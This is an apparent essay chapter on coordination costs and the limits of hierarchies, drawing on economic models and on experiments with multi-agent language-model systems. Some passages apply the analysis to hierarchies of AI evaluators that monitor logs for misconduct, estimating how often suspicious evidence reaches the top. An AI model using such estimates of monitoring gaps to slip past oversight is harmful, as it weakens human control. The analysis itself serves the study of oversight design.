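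Coordination cost is the time and output lost in fitting together the work of people or programs whose tasks depend on one another. Someone who designs a camera alone loses no time or output this way. Ten designers form 45 pairs, and any pair may be working on parts that need to match.

### The best size for a team

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that coordination cost is usually the tighter limit. In their model, a team has to carry out a whole range of tasks to make its product, and n identical members divide the range equally. The more members there are, the fewer tasks each has, and the more time each can spend on learning and doing every task. Output per member, B(n), therefore rises with n, but so does coordination cost per member, C(n). Net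 output per member, B(n) − C(n), is highest where

B′(n) = C′(n),

which means that one more member would add as much to everyone's coordination cost as to everyone's output.

Suppose each of n members produces 10√n units a day and loses half a unit a day for every colleague. Then B′(n) = 5/√n and C′(n) = ½, which are equal at n = 100.

| Members | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
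|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 225 | 150 | 112 | 38 |
| 400 | 200 | 199.5 | 0.5 |

If only 60 workers were available, all should join one team, and the size of the market would limit the team, as Smith thought. With more than 100 available, coordination cost limits it. Halving the cost per colleague would raise the best team size to 400, and so would doubling what specialists can produce. Becker and Murphy use the second effect to explain why specialisation grows with knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors by the time they wrote.

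Their evidence consists of examples, which often have other explanations. They ask, for example, why the pin factories in Smith's England did not merge and divide the work more finely. Coordination cost is one possible answer, but they concede that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served different local markets.

Becker and Murphy also define coordination cost very broadly. It includes shirking, which gets worse as each member's share of the output shrinks, "hold-up", in which a member demands a larger share because the others cannot finish without him, and honest failures to match tasks or pass on information. They combine all of these in C(n). Dessein and Santos (2003) point out in *The Demand for Coordination* that Becker and Murphy do not model where the costs come from.

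The limit on team size that would remain if nobody pursued private ends depends on how much of the coordination loss comes from shirking and hold-up. If they accounted for 0.3 of the 0.5 units lost per colleague, removing them would raise the best team size from 100 to 625. If they accounted for the whole loss, removing them would leave no limit.

### Reading what specialists write

Even without any loss of control, people in a hierarchy would still spend time reading each other's reports. In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994), people process one type of information faster if they specialise in it, but their colleagues then need time to absorb the results. Working together is efficient when the time saved by specialising exceeds the time spent communicating.

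Suppose one person needs 120 minutes to work through a case with legal and technical aspects. Two specialists need 40 minutes each, and one spends another 10 minutes reading the other's report, so the case takes 90 minutes of staff time. Four narrower specialists might need only 64 minutes between them, but someone then has to spend 30 minutes reading three reports, which brings the total to 94. The case therefore takes the least staff time when two specialists share it.

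Coordination costs limit how many people should share a case, but a firm with twice as many cases can hire a second team of specialists. Bolton and Dewatripont found that efficient networks are centralised, that people should delegate only when they are overloaded, and that all items should pass through roughly the same number of people on their way to the top. An earlier version of their paper, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), emphasises that a firm can save time by restricting who communicates with whom.

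### Links between pairs and links in a tree

Arranging people in a tree can greatly reduce the number of links between them. If everyone in a group of n people deals with everyone else, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 people that is 4,950 pairs, the same number as for Kaldor's 100 decisions. A tree connects n people with n − 1 links, so 100 people need only 99.

In the team example, each member lost half a unit a day for every colleague. If members dealt only with their superior and their direct subordinates, with the same loss per contact, the average loss would be just under one unit a day in a team of any size. Net output per member would then be about 10√n − 1, which keeps rising as the team grows. The limit of 100 members came entirely from the assumption that everyone has to deal with everyone else.

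A tree saves links by leaving most pairs without one. In a tree with a span of 10 and 1,000 units at the base, there are 499,500 pairs of units:

| Lowest superior that both units share | Pairs of units |
|---|---|
| Their immediate superior | 4,500 |
| A superior on the second level | 45,000 |
| The root | 450,000 |

About 90% of pairs of units share no superior below the top of the hierarchy. A message between two such units has to pass through five intermediaries, who may delay or garble it.

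Whether this matters depends on which units need each other. Suppose a tree has 1,000 units and each depends on two others, which makes 1,000 dependent pairs. If these are scattered at random, the root has to coordinate about 900 of them. In a tree with 10,000 units it would have to coordinate about 9,000, so its limited time would cap the size of the organisation. If good grouping leaves only 1% of the pairs in the smaller tree divided at the top, the root has to coordinate just ten. To keep the number at ten when the organisation grows tenfold, that share has to fall to 0.1%. A tree can therefore keep growing only if dependence between distant units becomes rarer quickly enough as it grows. Grouping related units together, as Crémer proposed, achieves this only if the work falls into fairly separate parts.

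Evaluator trees face the same problem. Two pieces of a 1,000-piece log may look suspicious only in combination, like the spare password and the switched-off login record. If they come from random places in the log, there is a 90% chance that only the root could see both. If each report on the way up keeps an observation 90% of the time, both reach the root only 53% of the time.

An organisation can add direct links between branches. Patacconi recounts how Boeing, under pressure from competitors, cut the first phase of product development from four years for its 727 airliner to four months for the 747. The company used liaison staff and task forces that worked across departments to cope with the resulting confusion. In the tree with 1,000 units, a direct link for each of the 1,000 dependent pairs would roughly double the number of links, but linking every pair of units would take far more.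 But someone has to know which pairs need a link. Kodak's designers could have talked to each other if they had realised that a change to one part affected another.

### Late software projects

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the best-known illustration of these costs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn about the project from people already busy with it, and they add to the number of pairs who may need to talk. A team that grows from 10 to 15 people has 50% more staff but 133% more pairs.

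Later studies of open-source software disagree about whether larger teams are less productive. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output grew faster than the number of contributors. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They linked the size of the fall to how quickly the network of developers editing the same code expanded. This fits Brooks's explanation, but larger projects may also attract more casual contributors, which would lower average output even if coordination took no time. Brooks's claim was also narrower, because it concerned adding people to a project that is already late.

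### Ranking coordinators and specialists

Even when someone sees how two branches could work together, specialists may already have committed their branches to other plans. Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, asked who should have priority. In their model, each of a firm's assets has a chain of command, and the most senior person who has an idea for using the asset decides. In a firm with two factories, for example, a specialist thinks about how to use one factory, while a coordinator thinks about how to use both together and needs control of both to achieve anything.

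Suppose that each factory's specialist has an idea half the time, worth 10, and the coordinator has one a fifth of the time, worth 30. The average results are:

- If the coordinator is senior, her ideas bring in 6. The specialists bring in 8, because she overrules them a fifth of the time. The total is 14.
- If she is junior, the specialists bring in 10. She can act only when neither of them has an idea, which adds 1.5. The total is 11.5.

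If her ideas were worth only 12, the firm would earn slightly more by making her junior (10.6) than senior (10.4). But it would earn more still, 12.5, by making her a third specialist. Hart and Moore proved more generally that if ideas become rarer as responsibilities become broader, someone whose responsibilities include all of another person's and more should be the senior of the two.

The proof that the best chain of command is a tree requires useful combinations of assets to be nested, which means that for any two, either they do not overlap or one contains the other. If they are not nested, a tree may not be best. In one example, one person combines assets A and B, another combines C and D, and a third combines B and C. The best arrangement gives the third person two bosses, one for B and one for C.

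This problem can arise among people who want the same thing. In one of Hart and Moore's interpretations of their model, army officers share a goal but have no time to compare ideas during a battle, so the soldiers obey the most senior officer who gives an order. Monitoring the officers' conduct would not give them more time. The model does not limit an organisation's size, because the numbers of people and assets are fixed. It does show that dividing an organisation into separate firms is better when the gains from using its assets together are small.

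### Plans instead of messages

People can also coordinate by following a plan agreed in advance, which removes the need to communicate but prevents them from responding to local events. Dessein and Santos (2006) model this trade-off. An organisation has n tasks and gives t of them to each worker. Each task should fit local conditions, which only the worker in charge of it observes, and all the other tasks should fit what that worker does. Workers tell each other about their local conditions, but each message gets through with probability p.

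As Garicano and Prat set out the solution, a worker should adjust to only a fraction r of any local change:

r = φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)),

where φ measures the importance of fitting local conditions and β the importance of fitting the other tasks. The term (n − t)(1 − p) is the average number of tasks in other hands whose workers will miss the message. The table shows the results when φ and β are both 1, each worker has one task and half the messages get through. Losses are measured so that ignoring local conditions completely costs 1 per task.

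| Tasks | Best adjustment to local change | Loss per task | Loss per task if workers adjusted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 499.5 |

If workers always adjusted fully, the loss per task would grow in proportion to the number of tasks. But the organisation can fall back on its plan, so the loss per task never exceeds 1. Large organisations in this model ignore local knowledge but still function. How much they lose by ignoring it depends on how unpredictable local conditions are. An assembly line can combine extreme specialisation with extreme interdependence because its workers' movements are scripted. A script is of little use to an evaluator looking for an unforeseen kind of misconduct.

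An organisation that needs to adapt can give each worker more tasks, which reduces the need for messages but sacrifices some specialisation. Moderate increases tend to do badly. With ten tasks, giving each worker five instead of one lowers the loss per task only from 0.82 to 0.71, while giving one worker all ten eliminates it. If each extra task in a job adds 0.08 to the cost of doing a task, the total per task is 0.82 with one task per worker, 1.03 with five and 0.72 with ten. Dessein and Santos therefore expect organisations to be either rigid and specialised, or flexible with broad jobs and a lot of communication.

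Better communication can therefore reduce specialisation, contrary to what Becker and Murphy's model might suggest. In the same example, widening jobs from one task to five saves 0.07 per task if no messages get through, 0.14 if 80% do and 0.11 if 95% do. When communication is very poor, workers follow the plan anyway, so broad jobs bring little benefit. As communication improves, workers start adapting, and broad jobs help them stay coordinated. Dessein and Santos offer this as an explanation for the spread of broader jobs and teamwork as information technology made communication cheaper.

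### Work that people do twice

Poor coordination can also lead people to repeat each other's work. Patacconi quotes a 1940 complaint that, for American government statistics, an electricity company had to report its payroll or number of employees to six federal offices on 12 different forms. In his model, a manager divides a task among subordinates, but their jobs overlap, so the total work grows by some factor. The manager can reduce the overlap by spending more time planning.

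The overlap multiplies from level to level. If each division of the work adds 10%, three levels of managers increase the total by 33% and six by 77%. This resembles Williamson's compounding loss, although everyone in the model works towards the same goal. This compounding also explains why senior managers should spend more time on coordination. With a span of 10, there are 100 managers two levels below the root, so an extra hour of planning by each of them takes 100 hours, compared with one hour for the root. If both reduce overlap by the same percentage, they save the same amount of work at the base.

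Some duplication is useful, as when two evaluators independently write the same report. Only unplanned duplication is a coordination cost, and it does not necessarily stop an organisation from growing. If each added level made workers 15% more productive through finer specialisation, there would still be a gain despite a 10% overlap. Patacconi's hierarchies are finite because he fixes the amount of work, caps the span of control and requires every manager to spend a minimum time on coordination.

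### Limited specialisation and limited size

Becker and Murphy's limit applies to a team, which need not be a firm. They count everyone who contributes to a product as part of its team, so even the team that makes a pencil spans many firms. A firm can also contain many teams. In the example, a firm with 1,000 employees could form ten separate teams of 100 and have a net output of 50.5 per member, the same as a firm with one such team. Their model therefore limits how finely people should divide the work, but not how large an organisation can become. The same is true of Bolton and Dewatripont's tradeoff between faster processing and more reading, at least when a firm grows by taking on more separate cases.

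Coordination cost limits the organisation itself only if the teams depend on each other and the cost per member keeps rising until it exceeds any gain from size. Dessein and Santos's model does not meet the second condition, because a fixed plan caps the loss. The tree with randomly scattered dependence meets both if the root must settle every dependence that crosses the top and neither a plan nor a direct link can do so instead. A ministry in which any new regulation may conflict with any existing one comes close to this case. A chain of similar shops does not, because one shop's actions seldom affect the others.

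## What perfect monitoring removes and what it leaves

Becker and Murphy's coordination cost combines shirking with honest failures to match tasks, and only the shirking would disappear if everyone were diligent. The other limits on hierarchies can have mixed causes too. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) traces organizational failures to people who either do not want to act together or do not know how to. Perfect monitoring would help only when people are unwilling.

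To find out which kind of cause a limit has, one can check whether its assumptions include slacking, misreporting or conflicting aims. If they include none of these, the limit also applies to honest and diligent people, so monitoring cannot remove it. If they include one, one can check whether the limit still follows without it.

### Two readings of perfect monitoring

On the weak reading of perfect monitoring, those at the top of the hierarchy know that every member did their honest best. When a shop manager sends a sales report, for example, head office knows that the manager wrote it carefully and truthfully. On the strong reading, those at the top can also see everything that members at the base see, so head office can also look at the shop's till, shelves and customers.

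Both readings assume that rewards or penalties depend on what the top observes, so that nobody gains by slacking or misreporting. Neither makes the top think faster. If it could process unlimited information instantly, it would not need a hierarchy. Van Zandt notes that in conventional models with fully rational people, one manager can run a firm of any size, even if subordinates have private information and conflicting aims. Mookherjee explains this with a theorem called the revelation principle. An owner who can achieve a result by delegating can also achieve it by asking everyone for their information, under rules that make honesty worthwhile, and then deciding everything centrally. Even a theory of hierarchies with dishonest members therefore needs some limit on thinking or communicating to explain why the hierarchy exists.

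### Delay, attention and expertise

Delay occurs in Radner's model even though nobody slacks or lies, so it remains under the weak reading of perfect monitoring. It also remains under the strong reading, because managers in these models can already read any raw figure but lack the time to read and combine the figures. According to Van Zandt, the head office of an overgrown organisation is out of touch because delays accumulate, not because of "a lack of access to raw data". Direct access would help with reports that sit in somebody's tray, but Radner's model already excludes such waits.

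Limited attention remains a constraint under perfect monitoring for a similar reason. The managers in Geanakoplos and Milgrom's model share a goal and lack only time to study. In Garicano and Prat's account of the model, a manager's error about a unit's costs is inversely proportional to her ability multiplied by the time she spends studying it. Suppose a manager has 40 hours to study four units, or ten hours each. If she gains access to 400 units and divides her time equally, she has six minutes for each, and her errors are 100 times as large. Access does her no harm, because she can ignore the extra units, but it doesn't give her more time to study.

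Under the strong reading, the root can recover details lost in summaries by going back to the original. But it needs a reason to look there and enough time. If the base has a million pieces of work and the root has time to open 50, it can check one piece in 20,000.

Scarce expertise also remains a limit under both readings, because the members of Garicano's knowledge hierarchy are already honest and seeing more problems would not give the experts more time. In the earlier example with 1,000 floor workers, experts who looked at every problem would have 1,000 to handle per period, instead of the 431 that reach them as questions. Access helps even less when a superior knows less than the people below. A hospital director could watch a whole operation and still not know whether the surgeon had chosen the right procedure. Under the weak reading, the surgeon would try to choose well but could still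 choose the wrong procedure.

### The two parts of coordination cost

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, FBI field agents could pursue leads in their own cases or work with others to find broad patterns that might reveal a planned attack. The bureau was highly decentralised, which suited ordinary crime-fighting, but Garicano and Rayo argue that decentralisation was a crucial cause of its intelligence failure. They treat the failure as a problem of incentives, because an organisation can measure and reward individual work more easily than joint work, so people shift towards individual work.

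Perfect monitoring would let the bureau reward joint work just as accurately. But an agent in one city might still have a lead that meant something only when combined with a lead in another city, and neither agent would know. On the strong reading, headquarters could see both leads, but it would see them among all the others, and 10,000 leads form about 50 million pairs that might belong together.

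Perfect monitoring therefore removes the part of coordination cost that comes from private motives, but not the part that comes from dependence between tasks. It also doesn't remove misunderstandings. Garicano and Rayo describe mergers in which the two companies' staff had incompatible ways of communicating, and closer monitoring would not have given them a common language.

### Rents for private knowledge

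Few models combine dishonesty with limits on thinking. Mookherjee (2005), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies and Incentives*, wrote that theorists had made no progress in combining the cost of processing information with incentives. In some models, however, members' private information limits the size of the hierarchy.

*Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) studies firms whose members know things about the firm's capabilities that their superiors do not. Members can use this knowledge to earn a rent (more than the least they would accept). The resulting cost to the firm grows with the number of levels between the person who has the information and the person who decides.

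Suppose an owner values a job at 100, and the worker's cost of doing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the worker knows the cost. If the owner deals directly with the worker, the most profitable price to offer is 50, which the worker accepts half the time. Now suppose the owner instead pays a manager 50 whenever the worker does the job. The manager knows no more than the owner did and also wants a profit, so he offers the worker 25. Each further manager halves the offer again:

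| Managers between owner and worker | Price offered to the worker | How often the worker accepts | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 6.25% | 3.1 |

The job is always worth doing, but with three managers it almost never gets done. A rival with fewer levels would earn more on every job, so McAfee and McMillan concluded that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry. Their earlier working paper, *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1990), states directly that these costs limit the size of the firm.

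This limit disappears on the weak reading. If nobody could gain by hiding what they knew, the owner could ask the worker for the true cost and pay exactly that. The worker would always accept, and the owner's average profit would be 50 however many managers passed on the message. The monitoring has to cover the honesty of reports as well as effort, because nobody in the example slacks and watching effort alone would not remove the limit.

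The owner can remove the part of the cost that grows with depth with much less than perfect monitoring. In the example with one manager, the owner could charge the manager 25 in advance and then pay him the full 100 for a completed job. The manager would offer the worker 50, the worker would accept half the time, and the owner would again make 25. But whenever the worker refused, the manager would lose the 25 he had paid. Mookherjee explains that McAfee and McMillan's result depends on managers having limited liability, meaning that nobody can make them bear such a loss.

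Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that delegation need not add incentive problems if the owner can monitor contributions well enough and makes contracts in the right order. Mookherjee's survey describes an arrangement in which the owner signs a contract with the manager before the manager talks to subordinates, and then pays the manager a share of the division's profit. The owner has to see what the manager pays subordinates, but not what they say to each other. The arrangement is vulnerable to collusion because each extra dollar paid to a subordinate costs the manager less than a dollar. The two can gain by inflating the payment and sharing the difference, which perfect monitoring would expose.

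### Dishonest referrals

A knowledge hierarchy depends on people passing on the problems someone else should handle. Garicano assumed they do this willingly. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) asked what happens when people would rather keep the valuable problems for themselves. For example, a lawyer may realise that an injury claim needs someone with more trial experience, but would lose income by giving it up.

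Suppose half of all cases are small and half are large. A small case brings in 40 if a junior lawyer handles it and 45 if a senior one does. A large case brings in 100 with the junior and 200 with the senior. The senior's time is worth 50 on other work. The junior should therefore keep small cases and pass on large ones, but only the lawyer who has examined a case knows its size.

If the senior lawyer offers a fixed price for cases, the price must be at least 100 to persuade the junior to give up a large one. At that price, the junior will pass on small cases too. The average case will then bring the senior 122.5, which is less than the price plus the value of her time, so she will not make the offer. The junior keeps every case, and each large one brings in 50 less than it would if the senior handled it, after subtracting the value of her time.

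A fixed price works for downward referrals. A senior lawyer who sells cases to a junior for 20 each will pass on the small ones and keep the large ones, which is efficient. But a knowledge hierarchy mostly needs upward referrals, and a fixed price fails for those.

The lawyers could share the income from a case instead, but the senior would keep only part of what her work earns, so she would have less reason to work hard on it. Garicano and Santos show that partnerships, in which lawyers agree in advance how to share cases and income, can sometimes support referrals that a market cannot. But partners may put less effort into the cases they keep.

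The model assumes that only an expert can tell what a case is worth, and also that nobody else can observe the case's value or a lawyer's effort. On the weak reading of perfect monitoring, the junior describes each case honestly and the senior works as hard as she should, so the incentive problem disappears. The expert's limited time for diagnosis and any honest mistakes in it remain, which returns the model to Garicano's original hierarchy.

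Even without monitoring, dishonest referrals do not obviously limit an organisation's size. Garicano and Santos note that a firm could hire someone who only diagnoses cases and has no reason to keep any. The loss from dishonest referrals is then at most the cost of employing that person. Their model has only two lawyers, but a larger firm could presumably hire proportionally more diagnosticians.

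### Effort and honest mistakes

People may also agree on what the organisation should achieve but dislike the effort of reading reports properly. Grüner and Schulte studied this combination in *Speed and quality of collective decision making* (2010). They found that whenever one person would have enough reason to process all the information, a group dividing the work would too, and that a group can have enough reason even when one person would not.

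Suppose a decision is worth 10 to every member of a group if all eight reports are read carefully, and nothing otherwise. Reading a report or a colleague's result takes effort that a member counts as a loss of 2. One person reading all eight reports would lose 16 to gain 10, and would not bother. Four people could read two reports each and then combine their results in pairs. The busiest would read two reports and two colleagues' results, a loss of 8, so all four have reason to do their part if they expect the others to do theirs.

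Effort is therefore a reason to divide work rather than to keep a hierarchy small. Perfect monitoring would remove this reason, because the organisation could pay one person to read everything carefully. Dividing the work would still save time, however. In an earlier version, *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision-Making II*, Grüner and Schulte (2004) added that there may be limits to how far an organisation should divide the work.

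A large group can also perform badly when each member bears the burden of reporting. In *Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2018), members with common interests each decide whether to report what they know. If nobody can commit to a decision rule, a large group almost always decides correctly in one of two possible situations but keeps making mistakes in the other, however many members it has. Payments between members restore the best outcome, so this failure would disappear under perfect monitoring if the organisation rewarded people for reporting.

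Honest mistakes would not. In a companion paper, Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, managers who all want the best project compare projects two at a time and sometimes reject the better one. Suppose there are 16 projects and each comparison is right 90% of the time. With Radner's skip-level arrangement, their formula gives these results:

| Managers | Chance of choosing the best project |
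|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 8 | 66% |

A single manager compares each new project with the best one so far, so the best project may have to win 15 comparisons in a row. With eight managers, it has to win only four. Adding people and levels therefore improves the decision, although the chance of picking the best project still falls as the number of projects grows. With 1,024 projects, that chance is 35% for 512 managers and under 1% for one. Schulte and Grüner also found that skip-level reporting leads to better choices than the balanced hierarchies they examined. This is consistent with Cukrowski's results, because everyone in their model judges by the same standard.

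On the weak reading, these mistakes remain by definition. On the strong reading, the top manager could look at the rejected projects again, but this would take time, and the manager could make the same kind of mistake.

### The cost of monitoring and the distance of limits

One objection is that monitoring itself takes attention. A thousand employees working 40 hours a week produce 40,000 hours of work for someone to watch. In one version of Calvo and Wellisz's model, employees know when they are being watched, and the owner's own time limits the size of the firm. That limit comes as much from scarce attention as from slacking, and assuming free monitoring removes both causes.

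Perfect monitoring is only a thought experiment. If a limit on hierarchy size remains even when monitoring is perfect and free, it will also remain in real organisations, where monitoring is costly and incomplete. Real organisations may also face limits that perfect monitoring would remove.

A limit can also remain but be too high to matter. For example, if perfect monitoring left only a 1% honest loss at each level of Williamson's firm, the best size would still be finite but, as calculated earlier, impossibly large.

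Other causes that remain under perfect monitoring limit size only with a further assumption. Van Zandt's hierarchies can grow without limit if managers cost nothing, and Garicano's can grow by adding floor workers and experts in proportion. The table lists what each cause needs to limit an organisation's size.

| Cause of the limit | Weak reading | Strong reading | Further assumption needed to limit size |
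|---|---|---|---|
| Slacking and misreporting | Goes | Goes | Employees can foresee every check, or supervisors collude with them |
| Rents for private knowledge | Goes | Goes | Managers cannot bear losses, or the owner cannot see what they pay subordinates |
| Dishonest referrals | Goes | Goes | Separate diagnosticians are unavailable or become more expensive with size |
| Private cost of effort | Goes | Goes | Dividing the work further weakens the incentive to read carefully |
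| Delay | Stays | Stays | Old information loses value, and either managers cost money or the number of levels is fixed |
| Limited attention | Stays | Stays, but the top can look up lost details | Superiors cannot get good summaries from below |
| Honest mistakes | Stays | Stays, but the top can recheck some work | Mistakes increase with size by more than the gains from growth |
| Scarce expertise | Stays | Stays | Nobody can replace or duplicate the top experts |
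| Coordination: private motives | Goes | Goes | The loss per member keeps rising as the group grows |
| Coordination: dependence between tasks | Stays | Stays | Distant units keep depending on each other, and neither plans nor direct links can replace the root |

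## Experiments with groups of AI agents and stacked evaluators

Most of the evidence for limits that would exist even with perfect monitoring comes from mathematical models, because researchers cannot easily rerun a company with twice as many managers. They can run such experiments with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task step by step. For example, they can give the same task to one, five or a hundred agents and count every message.

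### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work in parallel, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, a coordinator divides the task among the agents, checks their results and combines them. This is a tree with one level above the base.
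- In a decentralised group, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its agents also talk to each other.

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task set, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six task sets. Later papers still quote an earlier version, which had 180 combinations and only four of the task sets. Groups and single agents had the same prompts, tools and total budget for reasoning, so a group could not do better merely by thinking more. These are the average success rates:

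| Task set | Single agent | Centralised group | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

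Groups had a large advantage only in financial analysis. Across all six task sets and all four kinds of group, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%. The small differences in software repair and command-line work may be due to chance, since each combination in those sets covered only 20 tasks.

The difference between the first and last rows fits the theory of coordination cost. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another can read a company's filings, and a third can study its operations, and none of them needs the others' results until the end. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. The centralised groups had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could see both itself.

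Groups also tended to help less when a single agent already did well, and Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. Some drop is to be expected, because an agent that solves most tasks alone leaves less room for improvement. The threshold is only a rough guide, since decentralised groups did better than single agents at office tasks, where single agents' success rate was well above 45%. The statistical support is also fairly weak, because results from the same task set resemble each other and there are only six sets. After a correction for this, the estimated drop in the benefit of extra agents was no longer statistically significant. The main remaining finding was the less interesting one that groups do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

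### Overhead and the spread of errors

Kim and colleagues measured overhead by counting turns. In each turn, an agent reasons and responds. They also analysed the agents' logs for extra work caused by coordination failures, to estimate how far errors spread.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate | Estimated spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% | 1.0 |
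| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Centralised groups therefore needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent for about the same success rate. By the researchers' count, they also had less than a third as many successes per token. If both had used the same number of tokens, their similar success rates would have meant similar numbers of successes per token, so the budget matching presumably left out some of the tokens used for communication.

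Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%, so the last column does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the analysis included the other measures, the estimated spread of errors did not significantly predict success by itself. Each arrangement has only one value for each measure, which the researchers applied to all six task sets, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of overhead from that of spreading errors.

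There is better evidence that a coordinator catches some honest errors. Agents overlooked information established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones.

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. Going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, from about 24 to 69. But the formula mixes the effect of numbers with the effect of arrangement, since three independent agents took 11.4 turns on average and three decentralised ones 26.1.

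When the budget is fixed, every turn spent on communication leaves less of it for reasoning. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised groups gained little from having more than five agents. These limits depend on the fixed budget, so an organisation that buys more computing as it adds agents might reach them later or not at all.

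### Larger budgets and deadlines

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) let the budget grow with the number of agents. The agents worked mostly in sequence on 89 command-line tasks, and each read summaries of the earlier agents' work. In the largest group, separate agents explored the system, planned the work, carried it out, tested it, refined it, approved it and summarised it.

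| Agents | Success with GPT-5-mini | Success with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% |

The weaker model, GPT-5-nano, gained almost nothing from added agents. GPT-5-mini did best with five agents, but much of the decline at seven came from the time limit on each task. Its average number of timeouts rose from about three per run with one agent to 50 with seven. Because this limit comes from delay, a later deadline might have moved the peak to a larger group. The peak is also slight. The share of individual tests that GPT-5-mini passed ranged only from 51.4% to 54.3% across group sizes, and it varied by one to four percentage points between runs of the same group.

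Seven agents wrote about four times as many tokens as one, so even the improvement at three and five agents might have come from extra computing. The study did not test one agent with an equal amount of computing.

### Software overhead and communication patterns

Some overhead comes from the software that connects agents rather than from the need to coordinate. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, timed several software frameworks on the question "What is 2+2?" Asking the model directly took about half a second. Most frameworks took between half a second and 1.3 seconds, but one, Concordia, took over 30 seconds, about 60 times as long as asking directly. They then built a bare version of Concordia's basic design, in which agents interact through a shared environment, and it took about half a second.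 The delay therefore came from Concordia's implementation of the design and does not apply to organising agents in general.

They also had groups of 4 to 100 agents solve puzzles by sending messages along fixed links. In one puzzle, each agent had to choose a different colour from its neighbours. Hierarchies did this well, with a success rate of 98% for 100 agents. In another, all the agents had to agree on a single value. Larger hierarchies failed, but groups in which every agent could message every other agreed within three rounds at every size.

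A fully connected group of 100 agents reached agreement using about 2.6 million tokens, even though it has far more links than a hierarchy. The hierarchy used 8.3 million tokens over 15 rounds and still failed to reach agreement. But when 50 agents had to form pairs, the success rate was 80% in a hierarchy and 24% with full connection.

Most of these results come from single runs. The failure to agree also does not apply directly to an evaluator tree, because the tree only has to bring the important information to the root, and the root does not have to persuade every evaluator at the base.

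### One agent for each document

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to an evaluator tree. Each document in a collection went to a separate agent, which searched it for facts relevant to a question and wrote a report. Another model then combined the reports into an answer. Each collection had 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, and every document mattered to the answer.

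This system scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for a single model that read everything. It cost 38% as much, partly because the agents at the base used a cheaper model. A simpler system that retrieved a few passages from the whole collection scored 33.0. Dividing the reading saved money but lost some quality, although part of the loss may be due to the cheaper model and the use of searches instead of full reading.

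The system could also merge reports over several levels, but it never did, because all the reports for each question fitted into one batch. It was therefore a tree with a single level above the base, like the centralised groups in the study by Kim and colleagues. Akay and colleagues cite an earlier system, MegaAgent, in which up to 590 agents cooperated by dividing tasks over several levels.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

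A much larger group worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work:

1. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, whose members could send each other messages. Different groups worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that the equations always behave well and others that they can break down.
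2. About 100 agents spent roughly 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity, and solved it.
3. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point.
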